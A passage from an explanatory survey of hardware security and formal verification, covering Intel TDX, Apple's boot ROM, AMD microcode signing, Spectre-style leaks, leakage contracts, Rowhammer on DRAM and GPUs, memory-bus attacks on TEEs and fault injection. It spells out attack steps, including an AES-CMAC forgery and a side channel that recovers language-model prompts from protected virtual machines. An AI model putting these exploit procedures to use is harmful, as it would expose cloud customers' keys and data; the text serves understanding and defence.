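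The receiving server can create a protected machine either by initialising a new one with settings that the host chooses or by importing the settings of an existing one from an encrypted bundle. The Module allows both while the new machine is in a state called "uninitialised". Importing takes some time, so if an interrupt is pending, the Module pauses the import and returns control to the host. The machine stays "uninitialised" until the import ends.

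A malicious host can exploit the pause as follows:

1. It starts the import and floods the processor core with interrupts. The Module reads the settings, checks that debugging is off, stores them and pauses.
2. The host calls the initialisation function with debugging on and with another setting that is deliberately invalid. The Module accepts the debug setting, because a newly created machine may have it, and stores it. It then finds the invalid setting and returns an error, but it does not undo the change it has already made.
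3. The host resumes the import. The Module doesn't check the settings again, and the imported machine now has debugging on.

The flaw lets the host read the key that protects the migration data, decrypt the customer's memory, and build an altered copy of the virtual machine. It affects only virtual machines with migration enabled. Swidowski and colleagues wrote a working exploit. The host can carry out the attack on a single server by starting a migration without finishing it.

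Both functions check their own inputs correctly, so a proof that each one rejects bad inputs would not reveal the problem. One property that would have excluded it is that a failed call changes nothing. If a function returns an error, the virtual machine's settings must be the same as before:

error ⇒ settings after = settings before.

The initialisation function breaks this rule even without the import. If it had restored the settings after failing, the attack would not have worked, because the host needs the call to fail. A successful call would move the machine out of the "uninitialised" state, and the import could not continue from there. The rule needs an exception for calls that pause and resume, but an evaluator could ask for the rule without knowing about this bug.

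Beyer and colleagues studied the initialisation function, for which the tools solved 11 of 33 tasks. But the settings belong to a complex data structure, and the researchers had excluded integrity properties for such structures. The function that imports the settings was not among the 22 they studied.

Another suitable property is an invariant over all calls. As with the lock in the processor example, an engineer can add a bit to the model, here called `imported`, which becomes 1 once the Module has stored settings from a bundle. The invariant is:

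if `imported` = 1, then `debug` = 0.

An induction check over every possible call finds a counterexample. A state with `imported` = 1, `debug` = 0 and the machine still "uninitialised" satisfies the invariant, but a failed initialisation then violates it in one step. This state really occurs whenever an import pauses. Intel's fix adds a state for an import in progress, in which the Module blocks initialisation of the machine. The engineer can then prove that `imported` = 1 never occurs in the "uninitialised" state, and this supporting invariant rules out the counterexample.

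The proof has to allow any call at every pause, because a malicious host does not follow the normal order. Checking calls in that order, as in the project with Princeton, would not be enough by itself. The tools would also have to handle the data structures they failed on in the study. The right property is much easier to write down once someone has found the bug, and both Google teams found their worst flaws by asking what an attacker would want.

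### Failures at the root of the chain

Intel could repair the TDX Module by shipping a new version, but nobody can update the boot ROM in Apple's chips. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on that boot ROM that works on iPhones from the 4S to the X.

The boot ROM can receive replacement software over USB, so owners can restore a phone that no longer starts. Under certain conditions, it released a block of memory at the end of a USB session but kept a pointer to it. In the next session, it wrote incoming data through the old pointer into memory that by then held something else. An attacker could use this to run code inside the boot ROM and skip the signature check on the next program. The attack requires a physical connection and does not survive a restart, but Apple could remove the flaw only from new chips.

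A proof of memory safety like Amazon's rules out this kind of error if the model includes one USB session ending and another beginning. Checking only a single session would not have revealed the error.

AMD's failure was in the signature check itself. Its processors accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed a hash of it, which is useful only if nobody can construct a different update with the same hash. In 2025, researchers at Google disclosed that processors based on AMD's Zen designs computed the hash with AES-CMAC. That function is designed to protect messages between parties who share a secret key, and it makes a poor hash because anyone who knows the key can produce whatever output they want. The key had to be inside every processor, and it turned out to be an example key from a NIST publication.

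The forgery takes one line of algebra. AES-CMAC divides a message into blocks *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. Starting from *x*₀ = 0, it computes *x*ᵢ = *E*(*x*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ) for every block but the last, where *E* is encryption with the key. The output is

*t* = *E*(*x*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ₙ ⊕ *c*),

where *c* is a constant that anyone with the key can calculate. (This is the version for a message that fills its last block.) An attacker can choose every block except the last one freely, and then set

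*m*ₙ = *D*(*t*) ⊕ *x*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ *c*,

where *D* is decryption and *t* is the output for a genuine update. Substituting this into the formula for the output gives *E*(*D*(*t*)), which is *t*. AMD's signature on the genuine update is then also valid for the attacker's. The same calculation works on the public key that accompanies each update, which the processor also identified by its AES-CMAC value.

Google researchers demonstrated an update that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. Loading an update requires administrator rights, so the risk is greater on a rented server than on a personal computer. The server's host has those rights, and AMD's own TEE is supposed to protect customers from the host.

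Proving that the processor implemented AMD's check correctly would not have exposed the flaw, because the check worked as designed. A proof that only AMD can produce an acceptable update would have required the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. That assumption is false for AES-CMAC with a known key, and a cryptographer who saw it written down would probably have objected.

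### Unalterable or repairable code

An attacker can't overwrite unalterable code, but its bugs last as long as the chip. If the manufacturer can update the code, there must be a mechanism for checking that updates are genuine, and a flaw in that mechanism lets an attacker install updates too. It makes sense to keep the unalterable part very small and concentrate proof there. Apple's boot ROM still had to include enough USB software to recover a phone, and the bug was in that software.

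Repair also works only if users can tell whether a machine has been repaired. After the February 2026 disclosure, Intel planned a process it calls TCB recovery, which makes attestation reports show whether a server runs the corrected Module. This doesn't protect a customer who accepts any genuine Intel signature without checking the version. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to use the report to confirm that migration was off until the fix was in place everywhere, and then to set a minimum version in their migration policy. Otherwise, a virtual machine that started on a repaired server could move to one that still had the flaw.

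AMD fixed its signature check with a microcode update that uses a different hash function. A processor loses its microcode updates when it powers off, so an affected chip starts with the old check each time it powers on. The fix works only if the boot firmware installs it before an attacker can load anything else, and customers who don't trust the host have to confirm this by attestation.

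## Timing and speculative execution

A processor can execute every instruction exactly as its ISA requires and still leak secrets through timing, because the ISA does not specify how long an instruction takes. A confidentiality proof over the ISA therefore covers only attackers who cannot measure time, and *seL4*'s information-flow theorem has the same limit.

Caches give an attacker some of the largest timing differences. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, notes that a read can take a few cycles if the data is in a cache and hundreds if it comes from main memory. Processors fill their caches in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, typically of 64 bytes. An attacker who shares a cache with another program can time memory reads to work out which lines that program has used.

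### How a failed bounds check leaks data

The best-known variant of the Spectre attack exploits code like this, adapted from one of Reineke's examples:

```
if input < size_of_A then
    y := A[input]
    z := B[64 * y]
```

Each array element is one byte, so the factor 64 gives every possible value of `y` its own cache line in B. Suppose A has 16 elements and a secret byte lies where `A[1000]` would be. The attacker can choose `input` and read B, but has no permission to read the secret.

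Compare two runs with `input` = 1000, one in which the secret is 3 and one in which it is 7. According to the ISA, the check fails both times and neither run reads the secret. The registers and the rest of memory end up the same, so noninterference holds. On many real processors, the following happens instead:

1. The attacker first calls the code many times with valid inputs, which trains the processor's branch predictor to expect the check to pass.
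2. The attacker then calls it with 1000. The size of A is not in the cache, so the processor needs hundreds of cycles to fetch it and resolve the check.
3. Meanwhile, the processor continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. It reads the secret into `y` and loads line 3 of B in the first run, or line 7 in the second.
4. The size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards `y` and `z`, but leaves the line of B in the cache.
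5. The attacker times a read from each line of B. The fast one reveals the secret.

The attack breaks the assumption that the model includes every way information can leak. Cryptographers already knew about cache attacks and defended against them by writing constant-time code, which never branches on a secret, uses one to choose a memory address, or passes one to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. The example follows all of these rules because, under the ISA's semantics, it never accesses the secret. But the rules also relied on the assumption that instructions leave traces only if the program was supposed to execute them.

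Speculative execution does not invalidate proofs of integrity and functional correctness, because they concern the contents of registers and memory. The processor discards everything it computed on the wrong path, including any writes, and a copy in the cache does not change the value of the data. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a chip whose cores execute instructions out of order still produces only results that the ISA allows. A processor vulnerable to Spectre could satisfy the same theorem. The practical protection is weaker than this suggests, since the integrity theorem permits an attacker who steals an administrator's password through the cache to log in and change whatever the administrator may change.

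### Meltdown and Foreshadow

In the Spectre example, the victim's own code reads data it has permission to read. Programmers can repair such code with a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check, but they have to find every place that needs one. Intel's TDX Module still had such a flaw in the version Swidowski and colleagues reviewed. A malicious virtual machine could train the branch predictor, trigger a speculative read beyond the end of an array, and recover the Module's memory one bit at a time from the state of the cache.

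Meltdown, made public with Spectre, needs no vulnerable code in the victim because the attacker's own program reads an address that belongs to the kernel. Affected processors detected the violation, but before they raised the error, they had already passed the data to the next instructions, which could record it in the cache. Operating systems had been keeping the kernel's memory in every program's translation tables, marked as off limits. Developers responded by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the tables used while an ordinary program runs.

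Foreshadow, published in August 2018, bypassed the protection of translation tables. An entry marked "not present" should stop any access, but affected Intel processors took the address in the entry and looked for it in the nearest cache, without the later checks that protect SGX enclaves and keep virtual machines apart. Researchers extracted the keys that Intel's software used to sign SGX attestation reports, which anyone could use to forge a report. Related attacks let one virtual machine read cached data belonging to another. A hypervisor with a proof that its tables never give one customer access to another's memory would still have leaked data on these processors.

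### Leakage contracts

Programmers can't prove much about timing if they don't know what a processor may reveal, and manufacturers don't publish their designs in enough detail to tell them. A leakage contract adds to the ISA a statement of what each instruction may leak. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) developed the idea for processors that execute speculatively. Chip designers prove that the hardware leaks no more than the contract allows, and programmers prove that the permitted leaks reveal no secrets.

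Reineke's simplest example is a processor that divides in one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and in 32 cycles otherwise. The processor satisfies a contract under which division reveals the divisor, but this contract is stricter than necessary, because an attacker learns only whether the divisor is one of those two values. The processor violates a contract under which division reveals only the number being divided, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 should then be indistinguishable, but the first takes 1 cycle and the second takes 32.

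The general definition compares two runs. Let *σ* be the initial contents of the registers and memory, including the program, and let *μ* be the initial state of the caches, predictors and other microarchitecture. Let *C*(*σ*) be the sequence of facts that the contract lets the run reveal, calculated from the ISA alone, and let *H*(*μ*, *σ*) be what the attacker observes on the chip, cycle by cycle. The chip satisfies the contract if, for all *μ*, *σ* and *σ*′,

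*C*(*σ*) = *C*(*σ*′) ⇒ *H*(*μ*, *σ*) = *H*(*μ*, *σ*′).

For the software, the programmer proves, without reference to a cache, that *C*(*σ*) = *C*(*σ*′) whenever *σ* and *σ*′ contain the same program and differ only in secret data. It follows that *H*(*μ*, *σ*) = *H*(*μ*, *σ*′), which is noninterference on the real chip as far as the RTL describes it.

Under one possible contract, each branch reveals its direction and each memory access reveals its address. In the Spectre example, both runs reveal the same thing, that the check failed, but they leave the cache in different states, so the processor violates the contract. Its designers can either change the processor or weaken the contract so that memory accesses on wrongly predicted paths also reveal their addresses. Under the weaker contract, the example program is insecure, so its programmer has to add a barrier.

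Changing the processor may help only some programs. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* analyses proposed defences such as delaying speculative reads. With these defences, a program that confines untrusted code needs only ordinary bounds checks. Constant-time cryptographic code still needs extra checks or barriers because its key is already in registers, where wrongly speculated instructions can use it.

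Tools check the hardware side by reducing the comparison of two runs to a check on one circuit. The method in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) places two copies of the processor side by side, assumes that the contract reveals the same facts about both for *k* cycles, and uses a bounded model checker to search for a difference that the attacker can see. The tool also has to look ahead, because a timing difference may appear before the processor has finished the instruction that accounts for it under the contract.

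### The Granite proof

Most such checks assume that the processor implements its ISA correctly. In Granite, Lau and colleagues prove this as well. Their processor is a four-stage pipeline with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts, and memory-mapped I/O. Its multiplier finishes early if either operand is zero, so the contract lets a multiplication reveal whether an operand is zero. The contract also lets branches reveal their outcomes, and lets memory reads and writes reveal their addresses.

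The proof compares the processor with a shadow copy that has dummy values in place of secret data. When the real processor reaches a branch, the contract reveals the outcome, and the shadow uses it instead of its own. Addresses and multiplications are handled the same way. If the shadow's timing always matches the real processor's, the timing depends only on public data and on what the contract reveals. The proof would fail if the processor, on a wrongly predicted path, read from an address that depended on a secret. The contract never reveals that address, so the shadow could not reproduce its effect on timing.

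An ISA usually lets the processor choose the instruction after which it takes an interrupt. Ordinary refinement would let that choice depend on a secret, so Lau and colleagues require it to depend only on public information. (Leaks through interrupt timing undermined a security proof for Sancus, a small research processor.) Lau and colleagues also found a mistake in their own contract, which at first did not reveal the value written to the register that holds the interrupt handler's address. That value affects where the processor jumps next, so the proof could not succeed until the contract revealed it.

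Adding branch prediction to an earlier version of the design took less than a day and required no change to the specification. The predictor learns only from public information, so the real and shadow predictors always agree, and a wrong prediction cannot make a result incorrect. Adding interrupts and exceptions took more work, including changes to the specification.

What people must still trust is fairly short:

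- the contract, about 700 lines long;
- the definition of what the attacker observes;
- the models of memory and of the outside world;
- Rocq's proof checker;
- a 200-line program that prints the design as SystemVerilog.

Proving the software too removes the contract from this list. Lau and colleagues did this for a compiled program that runs the Salsa20 cipher. Their theorem states directly that the timing of the processor's output signals is independent of the key and the message.

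The result has limited relevance to Spectre because the processor, despite its branch prediction, never makes the speculative data reads on which Spectre depends. It fetches and decodes instructions on the predicted path, but executes each one only after all older instructions have finished. Server processors get much of their speed from speculative data reads. The proof also excludes the caches and assumes that memory's response time depends on addresses and never on the data stored there.

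### Time protection

An operating system can try to stop programs from seeing the traces other programs leave in the hardware. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that systems should do this as routinely as they protect memory, and describes a version for *seL4*. When switching between security domains, the kernel clears the caches and predictors inside the core. It divides larger shared caches by giving each domain memory pages that map to different parts of the cache. Clearing takes longer if the previous domain left more behind, so the kernel also extends each switch to a fixed length. Spectre can still bring a secret into the cache, but a program in another domain cannot detect it.

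A kernel can clear only the microarchitectural state that the hardware provides a way to clear. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), processors lacked the mechanisms to close the channels completely, even under a policy of strict separation. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) addressed this by adding an instruction, `fence.t`, to the open-source CVA6 processor. The researchers closed all the channels they measured only when they reset all state in the core that the ISA doesn't define. Some channels stayed open when they cleared just the components already known to leak, and even when they also cleared others they had identified by hand. The full reset slowed a 1 GHz system that switched domains every millisecond by 2.1 percent.

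A later version of the instruction works on OpenC910, the open-source release of the processor design with the GhostWrite flaw. In tests reported in *fence.t.s* (2024), it closed the channels through both first-level caches and the branch history table. Wistoff (2024), in *Hardware Support for Time Protection*, reported a 1 percent overhead for closing all channels within a core, but listed memory chips and the interconnect as still under investigation. RISC-V had not yet standardised the instruction.

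Proving time protection may not require a model of how long anything takes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposes treating each shared hardware resource abstractly and proving that the kernel either divides it between domains or resets it. If this covers every resource that can affect timing, one domain's timing cannot depend on another's secrets. The hardware must guarantee that the list of these resources is complete and that resets work. According to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, the group's partner PlanV plans to verify the implementation of `fence.t`.

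The kernel proof is also unfinished. Sison (2026) gave a progress report, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, at the seL4 Summit in September. In the abstract, Sison describes the verification as ongoing and credits a change of approach with removing the main reason the new work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs.

### Reading prompts from a protected virtual machine

Time protection works only if the kernel or hypervisor is trustworthy. Customers rent confidential virtual machines so that they don't have to assume this. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) shows what a malicious host can learn from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, without decrypting its memory or tampering with the hardware.

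The host first uses a legitimate TDX function to block access to chosen pages of the virtual machine's memory. When the virtual machine tries to access one of them, the processor stops it, which reveals the page to the host. To find which 64-byte lines the virtual machine used within a page, the host tries to read them. TDX returns only zeros, but the read time depends on whether the virtual machine has the line in a cache. Hornetz and colleagues combined these signals with two others into a tool that records a program's memory accesses line by line. In a standard test, the tool recovered an encryption key from a version of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables.

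They then attacked language models running inside the virtual machine. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer turns the text into numbers. For each piece of text, it computes a hash to select a short list in a table, then searches that list for a match. The hash function is public, so the entries that the tokenizer visits usually identify the text.

The host needed about six hours and thousands of its own prompts to find the table in memory, but the result stays valid until the program restarts. Once it has found the table, the host needs to observe each prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 short questions, using another language model to clean up the recovered text. They recovered 287 questions perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Gemma 3. In a second test on invented personal profiles, they recovered complete credit card details in 79 percent of cases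 for Llama and 94 percent for Gemma. The set-up favoured the attacker, with one virtual processor and a program dedicated to the test. Protecting the graphics processor would not have helped, because tokenizers typically run on the main processor.

TDX's threat model excludes side channels of this kind, so the attack does not contradict Intel's security claims. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following the company's guidance on side channels. This is correct for the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues tested a replacement table that produces the same access pattern for every lookup. Lookups were 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds, far less than the time the model needs to answer a short prompt.

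Intel's reply is much less satisfactory for software in general. Cryptographers normally write constant-time code, but a database or a spell-checker routinely chooses memory addresses based on confidential data, and a customer would have to find and rewrite all such code. Intel has also tried to make these attacks harder within TDX itself, with mixed success. One countermeasure was meant to stop a host from running a virtual machine one instruction at a time. *TDXploit* describes how a host could predict this countermeasure and then run the machine one instruction at a time with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which is better than without the countermeasure.

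### Which processors have a proved contract

Following guidance protects a program only if the processor leaks no more than the guidance assumes. A proof of a leakage contract would establish this condition. The table combines Granite with results that Reineke surveyed. All the processors listed are RISC-V designs whose source code is available or due for release.

| Processor | What researchers have shown |
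|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, all small and simple | A contract proved for runs of any length, assuming that the processor implements its ISA |
| Granite's four-stage pipeline | A contract and functional correctness proved together, with memory assumed |
| A simple out-of-order processor | A contract for speculative execution checked by model checking |
| BOOM, a complex out-of-order processor | Certain instructions proved safe to use on secrets, but no branches or memory accesses |
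| CVA6, which can run Linux | A contract inferred from tests, which may have missed leaks |

No commercial high-performance processor has a proved contract. Reineke writes that current techniques do not scale to such designs, and that outsiders could not apply them anyway because the designs are secret. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), which examined three out-of-order processors, likewise names scale as the remaining obstacle. Proofs about more abstract descriptions avoid some of this difficulty. *SCHERI* (2026) models a processor with CHERI, an extension that replaces ordinary pointers with hardware-checked capabilities, and proves that speculation in the model adds no leaks to programs that are safe at the ISA level. To apply this result to a chip, someone would still have to show that the chip's RTL matches the model.

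Manufacturers make narrower promises. Arm and Intel each offer a mode in which listed instructions take the same time whatever data they operate on, and RISC-V has extensions that guarantee this permanently. None of these promises rules out timing differences caused by speculative execution. A program that uses only the listed instructions on its secrets can therefore still leak those secrets when the processor executes a wrongly predicted path. Reineke considers it an open problem to express these promises as precise leakage contracts.

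## Physical faults and physical attacks

A leakage contract adds timing to the model of a processor, but the model is still digital. In the model, each memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 until something writes to it. Real hardware stores these bits as electrical charge, and an attacker who can disturb or observe the charge can break a security policy without contradicting any theorem about the model.

### Rowhammer

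Main memory is usually dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge in a cell's capacitor. The cells form rows of a few kilobytes, and the memory chip must activate a whole row to read or write any part of it. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes each row, typically once every 64 milliseconds.

Each activation of a memory row slightly speeds up the leakage of charge in nearby rows. Berger and Naseredini explain in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* that a single activation is harmless, but a program that repeats it often enough between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. This took more than a hundred thousand activations on DDR3 memory but takes only tens of thousands on modern chips, because manufacturers have packed the cells more tightly.

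Proofs about software typically model a write of the value *v* to address *x* with two equations:

*m*′(*x*) = *v*, and

*m*′(*a*) = *m*(*a*) for every address *a* other than *x*.

Rowhammer contradicts the second equation. It also contradicts the rule that a read leaves memory unchanged, since reads activate rows too. Berger and Naseredini give an example like this:

```
x := 1
while true do y := y + 1
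```

In the model, `x` stays 1. If `x` and `y` are in neighbouring rows and every access reaches the memory chip, the chance that `x` is still 1 falls with each pass through the loop.

A kernel proof relies on the second equation throughout. For instance, the invariant about seL4's scheduler queues holds while a program runs because the program cannot write to the queues. Attackers often target translation tables, where one flipped bit can make an entry point to a different page of memory. If that page also holds translation tables, the attacker's program can rewrite its own permissions, even though the kernel has run correctly. seL4's developers say their proofs don't cover events such as a cosmic ray randomly changing memory. Rowhammer is more dangerous than a cosmic ray because an attacker can repeat and aim it.

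Bit flips can also leak secrets. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in nearby cells, and the RAMBleed attack used this to read memory it had no permission to read.

### Defences in current memory

The main defence is Target Row Refresh (TRR), in which the memory chip looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows, so attackers activate other rows as decoys. Many systems also use error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors.

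DDR5, the current generation, seemed more resistant. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered its improved TRR and found that the few remaining blind spots were spread over many refresh intervals. An attack must therefore stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, so they designed one that detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 memory modules tested and gave an ordinary program administrator rights in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and the tests used a single AMD platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. The result shows that having DDR5 is not evidence of safety, although it does not show how other manufacturers' modules would perform.

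Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, a post about the same work, explains that current ECC was not designed as a security measure, and that TRR fails once an analyst understands how it chooses rows. Google helped define a replacement, PRAC, which counts the activations of every row and alerts the system when a count is too high. The DDR5 systems on sale at the time did not support it. PRAC also suits verification better than TRR, because an engineer can state and prove that no row exceeds a given count between refreshes. Engineers still have to measure whether that count is low enough to prevent flips.

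### Bit flips on graphics cards

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on the dedicated memory of graphics processors (GPUs). It produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A6000, enough to make machine-learning models less accurate.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such flips to take over the whole machine. A GPU keeps its translation tables in its own memory. By flipping a bit in one entry, the attacking program gained control of its own table and then of all the GPU's memory. The IOMMU worked correctly throughout and restricted which parts of main memory the GPU could reach, but those parts included data that NVIDIA's driver shares with the GPU and trusts. Corrupting this data made the driver write outside its own memory, which gave the attacker administrator rights on the host. A proof about such a driver would have to assume that any data the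 GPU can write could hold any value, as Beyer and colleagues did for the inputs to the TDX Module.

The attack required ECC to be off. Two cloud providers offered cards with ECC off by default, probably because it can slow a card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. In 2025, NVIDIA told owners worried about Rowhammer to switch ECC on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

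The usual kind of ECC sets its check bits so that any two valid blocks of data differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is the only valid block one bit away, so the hardware restores it. After two flips, no valid block is one bit away, so the hardware reports an uncorrectable error. After three flips, a different valid block may be one bit away, in which case the hardware changes a fourth bit and treats the wrong data as repaired.

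*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to activate the attacking rows much more often than the decoys. With ECC off, this produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. With ECC on, the card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card.

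They also gained administrator rights with ECC on, in two ways:

- A triple flip that ECC "corrected" to the wrong value let them repeat the *GPUBreach* attack, even with the IOMMU on.
- After a double flip, the hardware detected the error but let the program run for about another 10 milliseconds. This was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off.

Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes. The method worked on all four workstation cards of one generation, but not on the newer cards tested or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory used in most data-centre GPUs.

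NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network through which research institutions share computers, the company now says that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation. It recommends also using the IOMMU, which it says can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. The evidence supports "limit" better than "block". An IOMMU makes the A6000's 26 usable double flips much harder to exploit, but the A6000 also produced the triple flip that defeated both ECC and the IOMMU.

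### Putting the fault into the model

Berger and Naseredini show how a proof can allow for Rowhammer. In their model, each read or write gives a probability distribution over possible memories instead of a single result. An access can flip bits only within a fixed distance of the row it touches, but with any probability. They prove that a program that uses only locations too far apart to disturb one another behaves exactly as it would with perfect memory, and that noninterference carries over as well.

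Ordinary proofs then remain usable if we also assume that disturbance never spreads beyond the chosen distance and that the system arranges its data accordingly. Engineers can estimate the distance for a particular chip, but a later attack may exceed it. The Half-Double attack has already flipped bits beyond the immediate neighbours. Spacing data out also wastes memory. The published defence ZebRAM gives up at least half the memory by leaving unused rows between all rows of data. The theorem covers a small idealised language, so applying it to a kernel would take more work, including determining which addresses are physically close together.

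### Reading encrypted memory

Anyone who can run a program can attempt Rowhammer. An attacker who can open the server can also put a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and record the traffic. TEEs encrypt this traffic, and an earlier study estimated the cost of recording it at about $170,000.

Researchers published three much cheaper attacks in 2025. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The third, TEE.fail, extended WireTap's method to DDR5, and so to TDX and to SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

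The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. With key *k*, the processor stores the value *v* at address *a* as

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *v*).

The same value at the same address always produces the same *c*. An observer who knows that a program has just stored a certain value there can record *c* and recognise the value whenever *c* appears again, building a dictionary without learning *k*. Some digital signature programs first fill a table with known values and then use a few bits of the secret key at a time to select an entry. The observer learns those bits by matching the encrypted entries against the dictionary.

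Constant-time code does not protect secrets from an attacker on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a constant-time OpenSSL routine on an AMD server. Such code keeps secrets out of its memory addresses, but the values it stores still depend on those secrets. A leakage contract for this attacker would have to specify that the attacker learns whether two values stored at the same address are equal, and most constant-time code would be insecure under that contract. AMD had added a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone from recording the traffic directly.

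If the encryption also included a number that changed with each write, equal values would encrypt differently. Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, for up to 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped this protection from its server chips to support a terabyte, which also removed integrity guarantees and protection against an attacker who restores old data. Google also considers encryption without integrity checks to be of little use against Rowhammer.

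### What a stolen attestation key allows

Attestation for both SGX and TDX relies on a key held by one Intel-signed enclave on each server. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then forge reports and pass off unprotected software as running under TDX. Foreshadow had earlier made it possible to forge reports for SGX. A verifier that checks the signature, the software's hash and the version numbers would accept the reports forged with the recovered key.

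GPU attestation failed too. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine to attest to the connection between the GPU and the rest of the system. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application without the protection of confidential computing.

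An attacker who steals the key from a server they have opened can use it to sign reports on any computer, so a customer whose verifier accepts every genuine Intel key relies on the physical security of every machine that holds one. Guarding the customer's own server carefully does not help if the attacker can redirect the customer's connection to an impostor.

### When a physical exclusion is reasonable

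Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing processors.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) disagrees with the exclusion. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, he concedes that the attacks require physical access, but says that this is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. He is wrong about what the manufacturers promised for servers, because their documents leave physical security to the operator of the data centre. His claim better describes how people use the technology, since many buy it so that they do not have to trust the operator, who can open the server at any time.

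The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud provider and mainly fears intruders who take over the host's software. The company already trusts the provider to control who enters the building, and the TEE reduces how much else it must trust. The provider is still in the TCB because customers must trust it for physical security.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model leaves almost no protection for a network that lets strangers join with their own machines, because an attacker can join and have physical access to a node. Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, gave every participating node the same master key, protected by SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed all the network's private data.

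Some of these networks now require evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These rules address the right problem, since an attestation report identifies the chip and its software but not who can open the case. They also add whoever vouches for the machine's location to the TCB.

### Voltage and clock faults

An attacker can also cause errors inside the processor. In an RTL model, every circuit finishes computing the next value for its register by each clock tick. In the physical chip, if the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, some signals arrive late and the register stores a wrong value.

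A single error can reveal a secret key, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 for the RSA signature scheme. The public key contains a number *N* = *pq*, whose factors *p* and *q* are secret, and an exponent *e*. A correct signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies *s*ᵉ ≡ *m* modulo *N*. To save time, many programs calculate *s* separately modulo *p* and modulo *q*, and then combine the results. If an error affects only the second calculation, the faulty signature *s*′ still satisfies the equation modulo *p* but not modulo *q*. Therefore

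gcd(*s*′ᵉ − *m*, *N*) = *p*,

and anyone with the message and the faulty signature can factor *N*.

The program can protect itself by checking each signature before releasing it. In a model without faults, however, this check never fails. A functional correctness proof would succeed without it, and an optimising compiler that proved the check redundant could legitimately delete it. To show that the check is useful, an engineer has to add faults to the model.

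These attacks do not always require physical access, because processors let software adjust voltage and clock speed to save power. In 2017, the CLKSCREW attack used these controls to break the TEE on an Arm-based phone. Plundervolt, disclosed in 2019, let software with administrator privileges on some Intel processors lower the voltage and recover keys from SGX enclaves. Intel responded with updates that lock the voltage control. seL4 assumes that the hardware runs within its operating limits, so the TCB includes any software or firmware that can change those limits.

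### From the design to the chip

Someone at the factory could also insert a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip itself. A proof about the RTL would not reveal the change.

A hardware trojan can be very small. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a processor manufactured with a tiny extra circuit that collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. The charge leaks away in normal use, but a malicious program can make the wire switch so often that the charge builds up and changes the bit that records the processor's privilege level. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger this. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a design for a trojan with no extra circuit. It changes only the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors, and could make a random number generator's output predictable to the attacker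 while still passing standard tests.

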